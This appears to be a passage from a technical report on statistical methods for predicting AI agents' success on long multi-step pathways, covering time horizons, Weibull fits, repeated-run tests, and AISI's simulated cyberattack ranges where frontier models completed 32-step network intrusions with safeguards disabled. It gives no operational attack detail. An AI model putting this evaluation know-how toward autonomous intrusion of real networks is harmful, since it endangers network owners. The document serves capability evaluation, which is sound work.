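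In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, six of the ten factors that the human experts estimated were probabilities, which accounted for 30 of the 50 estimates in each round. Splitting each probability by whether the target is strongly or weakly defended would add 30 estimates, plus at least one for the share of strongly defended targets, bringing the total to at least 81. The process already takes experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario. Using several benchmarks for one factor takes even more work, because two benchmarks with five levels each have 25 combinations.

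The benefit depends on how much targets differ. The nine probabilities that multiply to 6.4% could be averages over equal numbers of weak and strong targets. If the failure rate at every step is 25% below average for weak targets and 25% above average for strong ones, true pathway success is 8.4%. If the failure rates are instead 50% below and 50% above average, true pathway success is 15%.

| Difference in failure rates from the average | Weak targets | Strong targets | All targets |
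|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 25% | 14% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 29% | 0.8% | 15% |

With the largest difference, ignoring the variation makes the estimate too low by a factor of about 2.3. Underestimating every step's probability by 9% would have a similar effect. Adding one node for the target's defenses could therefore improve the estimate more than asking the experts to refine each probability by a few percentage points. With the smallest difference, the factor is only 1.3, which is small compared with the disagreement between human and simulated experts about total damage.

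A guessed node can also make the estimate worse. If the targets hardly differ but the analyst assumes a difference of 50%, the network estimates 15% instead of about 6.4%. Evaluators can check whether the node is needed by first testing several steps against the same small set of simulated targets.

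## Constant failure rates over task length

The methods so far all start from a list of steps. Analysts without one can use the length of the work instead, because the product rule becomes a simple curve when a pathway consists of many small, equally hard steps.

Suppose an agent gets through each ten-minute piece of work with probability 0.89, whatever happened before. It then gets through an hour about half the time (0.89⁶), two hours a quarter of the time and three hours an eighth of the time. Success halves with every extra hour, so one hour is the agent's *half-life*. For work of length *t* and a half-life of *h*,

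success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that completes 70% of four-hour tasks should complete 49% of eight-hour tasks.

If each step fails with a small probability ε, the half-life is about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of work the agent can manage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain why an exponential fall in the error rate would make that length grow exponentially.

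### Time horizons and half-lives

AI agents often work much faster than people, so researchers measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built its best-known measure on this. Kwa, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's *50% time horizon* as the human task length at which the model succeeds half the time. They ran models on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and fitted each model's results with the curve

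success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simpler explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He showed that exponential decay in success rate with task length fitted METR's results about as well, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. If success decays exponentially, a model's 50% time horizon is its half-life, and its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times as long. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 0.25 times its 50% horizon. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure is final, and that agents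 seldom recover from mistakes.

Human success rates in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which lets the failure rate change as the work goes on:

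success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

The number *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls over the course of a task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. If κ is 0.6 and the success rate is 0.5 at a given task length, doubling the length lowers the success rate to 0.35, whereas a constant failure rate would lower it to 0.25.

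This changed Ord's mind, and in February he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably have no constant half-life and that their failure rates fall during a task. Hamilton had been more cautious, noting that the data were limited, that METR's curve fitted equally well, and that a task's length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data.

### Two explanations for one curve

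The claim that failure rates fall during a task doesn't follow from the Weibull fits. Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proved this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026). The proof starts from the fact that each point on the curve averages over many tasks, which can differ in difficulty even when people need the same time for them.

Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each task, the failure rate is constant. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 92% of the time if the task is easy and 50% if it is hard, for an average of 71%. On eight-hour tasks, the rates are 50% and 0.4%, for an average of 25%. Extrapolating from the 71% with a single constant failure rate would predict only 6% at eight hours. Average success falls more slowly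 than this because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy ones. The same mixture effect made the product rule's estimate too low for easy and hard targets.

Now suppose instead that all tasks of a given length are equally hard, and that the agent's failure rate falls as it works in a way that produces the same success curve, with 71% at one hour and 25% at eight. An analyst with one run per task could not tell which explanation is right, however much data they collected.

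Zhao shows that this result extends beyond the example. A mixture of constant-rate tasks can exactly produce any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less and any METR curve with β of 1 or less. Even if the failure rate rises during every task, the combined results can follow such a curve if tasks differ enough in difficulty. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore rules out only within-task shapes below 0.6.

Demographers have known for decades that a mixed population can show this kind of spurious decline. Ord raised the possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper but didn't address it when later changing views.

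### What a second run adds

Running each task twice separates the two explanations in the example:

| Task length | One run succeeds (either explanation) | Both runs succeed, if tasks differ and rates are constant | Both runs succeed, if tasks are alike and rates fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 hours | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 hours | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 8 hours | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

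If all tasks are equally hard, an agent's chance of succeeding twice on a task is the square of its chance of succeeding once. The chance of two successes is higher when difficulty varies, because a task that the agent has solved once is probably an easy one.

The third column also repeats the second column one row down. With a constant failure rate, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as likely as passing a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it holds for their average.

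Zhao turns this into a general test. Give each task a difficulty *Z* and let its chance of success be exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *k* now describes what happens within a task. The chance that two runs both succeed is

exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*) = exp(−*Z*(2^(1/*k*)*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Pairs of runs at length *t* therefore succeed as often as single runs at 2^(1/*k*) times that length. This factor is 2 if the failure rate is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises. An analyst can measure the factor by comparing the success curves for pairs and single runs, without knowing how difficulty is distributed.

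The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that the choice of which tasks to rerun doesn't change that mix. Zhao's estimates also assume that METR's type of curve describes single runs correctly. Interpreting *k* as a change during the work requires a further assumption, that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. This can't be checked with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths.

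### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's results, one with 170 tasks and the other with 228, which have 155 tasks in common. In the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence, no model's 95% interval was entirely within the range that indicates a falling failure rate.

For the strongest models, the results pointed the other way, toward a rising failure rate. In the older release, the intervals for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes lay entirely on that side, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. Two GPT-5 runs both succeeded on a task as often as a single run succeeded on a task 1.23 times as long, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.45. With a constant failure rate, that ratio would be 2. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the ordinary horizon was about 2.3 times as long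 as the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. With a constant rate, it would be four times as long.

The newer release's results are less clear. Runs from different batches could be compared for only five of its ten strongest models, and three of them had intervals on the side of a rising failure rate. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten had such an interval.

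Correlated runs could produce the same pattern. If a faulty server or a shared setting makes several runs fail together, the runs agree more than the task's difficulty alone would explain, and the failure rate seems to rise. Comparing different batches removes this problem only if the fault doesn't persist from batch to batch. Zhao's direct check for correlation within batches is weak. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time. The intervals also don't correct for the number of models and specifications.

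Even if the estimates are right, they don't necessarily mean that agents' mistakes compound. A task's difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time a person needs to do it. The negative result is much firmer than the positive one. Neither the Weibull fits nor the repeated runs give any reason to believe that agents become more dependable as they work.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Zhao's test relies on repeated runs of a task agreeing unusually often. Zhao takes the main figure from Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which examined 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. For 83% of model-task pairs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian expected about 60% if a model's chance of success depended only on the task's length and the runs were independent. The expected figure is high because many tasks are very short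 or very long for a given model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, which take people 90 minutes to three hours, and never solved another third. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each of these tasks, six independent runs would all have the same result on only 3% of them.

Other benchmarks show the same thing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet model five times on each of 87 tasks. The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* solved ten of its 128 tasks in all eight runs.

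| Benchmark and model | Runs per task | Average success per run | All runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 | 20 | 46.3% | 11.8% |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet | 5 | 19.3% | 13.8% |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, small agent | 8 | 19.5% | 7.8% |

If every task had the average chance of success, the last column would be below 0.1% in each row. How much the chance of success varies between tasks also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra's average is only 12 points above GPT-5.2's, but its chance of succeeding every time is four times as high.

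Agreement between runs is hard to measure. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet's results varied between runs on 25% of 87 tasks. In a second set of runs on 50 of the same tasks, with the same configuration, they varied on 46%.

High agreement between repeated runs shows that some tasks are easier for the model than others (or that the runs were not independent), but it does not prove that success at one step of a task is correlated with success at the next. Consider a two-step task that an agent completes in half its runs. It may pass each step 71% of the time, independently, or it may pass each step 50% of the time, always succeeding or failing at both together. In both cases, the final results of repeated runs are a random series with a 50% chance of success, so telling the cases apart requires a record of each step within each run.

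### From short tasks to a long pathway

As with easy and hard targets, differences in difficulty between tasks matter for a pathway only if its parts share the same difficulty. In the two-group example, an evaluator measures a success rate of 0.71 on one-hour tasks. The predicted success rate for an eight-hour pathway is 0.25 if the pathway has the same difficulty throughout. If each hour is instead drawn independently from the easy and hard tasks, the product rule holds and the prediction is 0.06. Repeating the one-hour tests would show that tasks differ in difficulty, but not whether the hours within a pathway do.

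The choice of curve matters about as much. If a model completes 90% of half-hour tasks, its predicted chance of completing a pathway that would take a person 20 hours is 1.5% with a constant failure rate, 18% with METR's curve at β = 1, and 38% with a Weibull curve at κ = 0.6. All three curves fit the half-hour result, so an evaluator with only half-hour tasks cannot tell which is right.

Long pathways depend on success rates close to 1, which are especially hard to estimate. The model would need a 98.3% success rate on each half-hour piece to complete the 20-hour pathway half the time at a constant failure rate. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's, though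 the two fit the existing data about equally well.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily for longer ones. A model tested only in the 2-to-30-minute range would seem almost unaffected by task length, and an evaluator who extended that trend would greatly overestimate its success on tasks of several hours.

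A pathway that mixes kinds of work needs a separate half-life for each kind. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Suppose a model has a half-life of ten hours on software work and ten minutes on visual work. A pathway with two hours of software work and ten minutes of visual work has a success rate of 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.44. Applying the software half-life to the whole pathway would give 0.86.

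The horizon estimates are uncertain. In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry estimated that one person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of its true length, and found that fitting other reasonable curves changed Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a consistent error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though their doubling time barely changed. If a pathway is exactly as long as the estimated half-life, an error of up to a factor of 2.3 in the half-life alone could put the true success rate anywhere from 0.20 to 0.74.

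METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The new tasks reduce the need to extrapolate to such lengths, but they are still different tasks from the short ones. METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A pathway whose stages are largely separate may therefore behave differently from a METR task of the same length.

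Zhao suggests cutting off the same task at several points and running each version repeatedly. An evaluator could do this with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathway, stopping after one, two and four hours. Because every version comes from the same task, the evaluator could not mistake differences between tasks for a change in the failure rate.

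## Predictions compared with measured pathways

A few studies have measured success on both the separate steps and the whole sequence, so we can compare the product rule's predictions with real results. The prediction is much too low in the largest study and much too high in another. Much of the error in both comes from how the researchers tested or graded the steps, not from dependence between the steps.

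### Chains of twenty subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on jobs that require a series of requests to web services. Each job starts with a request that has failed, for example because a login has expired, and the model must find the cause and finish the work. The researchers generated 13 simulated environments ("worlds"), most with a sequence of 20 subtasks. Every model attempted the subtasks separately and in chains of up to 20, with five runs of each.

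The models passed 92.9% of separate subtasks on average. They passed 74.4% of the 20-subtask chains, compared with the 41.4% predicted by multiplying the subtask pass rates. For chains of two, the prediction and the result were both about 84%, but only because large errors in individual worlds canceled out.

Wan and colleagues calculated the product separately for each model and world before averaging, so the gap can't come from some models being better than others or some worlds being easier.

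They suggest two explanations. The first is correlated competence, where an agent that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle the later ones too. Because the calculation already allows for differences between models and worlds, correlated competence can explain the gap only if some runs go better throughout than other runs by the same model in the same world. Lin and colleagues measured this kind of dependence in a simulated household and found that it ranged from very weak to moderate, depending on what counted as a successful step.

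The second explanation is selective grading. To pass a chain, an agent has to give the right final answer, leave the system in the right final state, and pass checks on the earlier subtasks that matter for the later ones. It can skip the other subtasks. Half of the successful runs on 20-subtask chains used 14 or fewer requests and other actions, which is fewer than one per subtask. Each separate test also requires its own final answer, so the product rule assumes that 20 correct answers are needed, but the chain requires only one.

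Selective grading could explain the whole gap. If the success rates on 20 equally hard subtasks multiply to 41.4%, each rate is about 96%. If only seven of those subtasks were necessary and they were independent, the whole pathway would succeed about 73% of the time, almost exactly the measured rate. Without knowing how many subtasks were necessary, an evaluator can't tell how much of the gap is due to dependence.

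The choice of worlds also raises the measured rate. Eleven worlds have full-length chains, but the 74.4% covers only nine. Wan and colleagues left out the other two because no model passed their 20-subtask chains in any run. Including them lowers the rate to 60.9%. In those two worlds the grader checked intermediate steps that the instructions didn't mention, so the excluded chains had the strictest grading of earlier work. They are solvable, since a reference solution passes, but the models may have failed because of these unstated requirements.

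Nine worlds are a small sample, and two of them account for most of the failures. Of the 219 failed runs, 169 (77%) passed every check on the system's state and failed only on the final answer, and all but two of these came from those two worlds. In the other seven worlds, the models passed about 92% of the 20-subtask chains, roughly the same as their average on a single subtask. The drop from 92.9% to 74.4% therefore comes mostly from two difficult final answers rather than from errors building up over 20 steps.

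Wan and colleagues published the records of all their runs. Other researchers could use these records to find which subtasks each run completed, multiply the subtasks' completion rates, and compare the product with the share of runs that completed every subtask.

### Skills that work alone but fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that small language models' success rate on two steps together is far below the product of their success rates on each step alone. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained short blocks of numbers that make a model perform one operation when placed before the input. For example, one block shifts a row of digits to the left, and another swaps neighboring digits. Applied in that order to 26647378, they should give 66473782 and then 66747328.

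The researchers tested each of four models on 27 ordered pairs of digit operations, and repeated the training three times. They also tested three models on pairs of edits to a simple record. They compared putting both blocks into one prompt with running the model twice and giving the second block the output of the first.

| Task | Both blocks in one call | One block per call |
|---|---|---|
| Digit operations, four models | 0.9% to 6.4% | 88.2% to 100% |
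| Record edits, three models | 1.1% to 7.6% | 99.0% to 100% |

For all 27 digit pairs on all four models, the success rate in one call was significantly lower than the product of the two separate success rates in at least two of the three repetitions.

Combining the blocks must have changed how well each one worked, because negative dependence alone can't explain results this low. For the record edits, the researchers counted only pairs in which each block worked at least 90% of the time on its own. If the blocks had kept those rates when combined, both would have worked at least 80% of the time, by the lower Fréchet bound. The measured averages were below 8%.

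In further tests, most blocks failed when a gap of 20 empty positions separated them from the digits. Of 66 trained blocks whose effect was visible in at least 80% of outputs without the gap, 63 had a visible effect in less than 20% of outputs with it.

Training blocks together helped, but the improvement was specific to the partners they trained with. On two models, pairs trained this way reached median success rates of 98.0% and 95.3%. When the researchers replaced the partner with another block that performed the same operation and worked at least 90% of the time alone, the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. An evaluator who knew only the component scores would have predicted almost no change.

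These skills are artificial, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters. Written instructions worked better than trained blocks and are closer to how people normally use language models. With instructions, the largest model came within 10 percentage points of its two-call result on 17 of 29 pairs of record edits. The two-call condition is also more like most harmful pathways, in which an attacker finishes one step before starting the next. The product rule was roughly right in that condition, although two calls also give the model more computation.

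Another experiment doesn't show whether the product rule overestimates or underestimates success, though it resembles a test of the rule. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and measured how often a single run solved both. The models averaged 8.2%, with rates from 2.0% to 19.6%. DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had the lowest rate, solved the second problem in 60.4% of pairs when it worked on the problems in two stages and had up to four tries at the second.

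To get 60.4% from four tries, the average success rate per try must be at least 15%. If the first problem is equally hard, the product is at least 2.3%, which is close to the measured 2.0%. But the success rate per try could be much higher, and the product would then be far above the measured rate. Both answers also had to share a limit of 10,240 tokens, whereas the two-stage procedure allowed that many for each. A run that used too many tokens on the first problem could run out before solving the second.

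### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network behind the 32-step results that Anterola and colleagues use. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI usually reports the average number of steps a model completes, but this average doesn't determine how often the model completes the whole attack.

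Suppose a model averages 22 of 32 steps over ten runs, or 220 steps in total. At most six runs can have completed all 32 steps, since seven would require 224. All ten may also have fallen short, for example if every run stopped at step 22.

An analyst could try to fill this gap by assuming that every step is equally hard and independent of the others. Choosing the step rate that gives the measured average then produces a predicted completion rate:

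| Model | Average steps | Predicted completion rate | Runs that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The prediction is too high in every row. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance in any one row, but the consistent overestimate suggests that some steps are much harder than others, so many runs pass the easy steps and then stop at a hard one. Positive dependence between steps wouldn't explain the overestimate, because it tends to produce more complete runs for the same average.

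The failed runs were also more similar across models than the averages suggest. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

The figures for Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues list this result next to an average of 22 steps, but AISI reported that average for the first checkpoint. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a difference at least as large as the one between their 3 and 6 completions would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

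The sources also differ on GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card, report 2 completions in 10 runs, while AISI reports 3. The difference hardly matters for estimating the completion rate, because with so few runs the 95% interval for 2 completions in 10 is already 3% to 56%.

The number of steps in a pathway does not show how hard it is. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in one of AISI's early ranges three times, but it never completed Cooling Tower, another early range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, reports that the most recent of those models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

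### Step counts are not step scores

Researchers can't test the product rule with these step counts, because the counts come from full runs. According to TechInformed, the steps are checkpoints along a largely sequential path. If an attacker has to complete them in order, the share of runs that complete step 20 is the probability of passing all of the first 20 steps, not the success rate on step 20 alone.

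If three independent steps have success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 when tested separately, then in full runs 90% of attempts should complete the first step, 45% the second and 40.5% the third. The last figure is already the success rate for the whole pathway. An analyst who mistook these three percentages for the success rates of individual steps and multiplied them would get 16%.

Dividing each share by the one before it gives the conditional success rates, but few runs reach the later steps, as in the milestone example. Each run also has a single budget of 100 million tokens for all 32 steps, so a run that uses many tokens on the early steps has fewer left for the later ones. Testing each step separately would give each one a fresh budget.

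A full run also can't show why an agent stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, with Opus 4.6. The two performed about equally on 70 separate cybersecurity tasks, at all four difficulty levels. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep planning over a long task. Testing it on the next step from a prepared starting point could help distinguish these explanations.

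The comparison suggests that models with equal component scores can get different results on a pathway. The evidence is weak because the 70 tasks are not the steps of the attack and AISI has only a few ranges. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a similar gap between individual tasks and sequences, and Irregular concludes that testing only separate tasks underestimates the risk. But if models fail at joining the steps, an estimate based on their separate scores would be too high.

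### A threshold at the first completed attack

Anterola and colleagues avoid combining step scores by basing their lowest cyber threshold on complete runs of The Last Ones, and one successful run is enough to reach it. They would fix the test setup, the number of runs and a budget of 100 million tokens per run in advance. They prefer requiring one success to a percentage cutoff such as 5% because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, and they expect people to dispute a specific percentage more than a first success. Reaching the threshold wouldn't by itself decide whether a developer may release the model.

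The number of runs therefore determines how capable a model has to be to reach the threshold:

| True completion rate | Chance of reaching the threshold in 10 runs | In 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

A developer that runs the test ten times would therefore miss a model that completes the attack one time in ten about a third of the time. Fixing the number of runs in advance makes the results comparable between companies, but zero successes in ten runs still isn't strong evidence of inability, because the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is 26%.

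The evidence that older models couldn't complete the attack is even weaker at the proposed budget. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 with no completions in 15 runs, but AISI notes that only five of the model's runs had the full 100 million tokens. With no completions in five runs, the upper confidence limit on its success rate is 45%.

Models soon passed this threshold. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in one of ten runs. Four closed models had already done so. The test measures its entire pathway, but that pathway starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, which no one defends. Anterola and colleagues propose higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for attacking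 well-defended targets.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The simulated network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack.

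With 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower 95% confidence limit on the completion rate is 78%. This limit applies only to the test conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore may not apply to an attack that starts from the intended point.

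This result would have been hard to predict from component tests. AISI had not planted a route, and the models found routes it had not planned, so evaluators had no agreed list of steps whose success rates they could measure and multiply.

### Novices in a laboratory

The randomized trial by Hong and colleagues is a rare study that allows people's success on a component task to be compared with their success on a whole sequence. More than half of each group succeeded at one laboratory task, but few completed the three-task sequence that included it.

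Everyone who completed the sequence had also passed that task, so the results give the completion rate among people who passed it. That rate was about 8% (4 of 53) for people with AI and about 12% (5 of 42) for people with the internet.

With so few completions, the 95% interval for the overall completion rate is about 3% to 11%. A product off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction could still fall within that range. The participants also had unlimited attempts at each task, so their results don't describe someone who gets only one attempt.

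### The direction of the error

The table includes the main comparisons from earlier sections as well as those above. "Too low" means the product rule predicted less success than the researchers measured.

| Study | Product rule's error | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 20-subtask chains | Too low: 41% predicted, 74% measured | Selective grading of earlier subtasks, only nine worlds, and two excluded because every model failed |
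| *When Skills Fail to Compose*, both record edits in one call | Much too high: at least 81% predicted, under 8% measured | Artificial skills, small models, and blocks that worked differently when combined |
| Liu and colleagues, pairs of mathematics problems | Unclear | Two answers sharing one token limit, and different procedures for single problems and pairs |
| AISI, 32-step attack | Not testable from step counts | No separate step tests, few runs, and no active defenders |
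| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | Unclear | Only nine completions, and unlimited attempts |
| Højmark and colleagues, milestones | Usually too low when only the final answer counted, mostly accurate when agents had to follow the milestones | Agents that skipped or reordered milestones, and only ten short tasks |
| Lin and colleagues, first 20 steps in a simulated household | Too low: 49% predicted, 62% measured | Rates taken from full runs, so mistakes that spread between steps add to the error |
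| Khanal and colleagues, long tasks | Too low for eight models, too high for two | Long tasks that differed in content from the short ones |
| Mavi and colleagues, chains of questions | Too low: about 6% predicted, 16% measured | A prediction that treats all questions as equally hard and all conversations as equally long |
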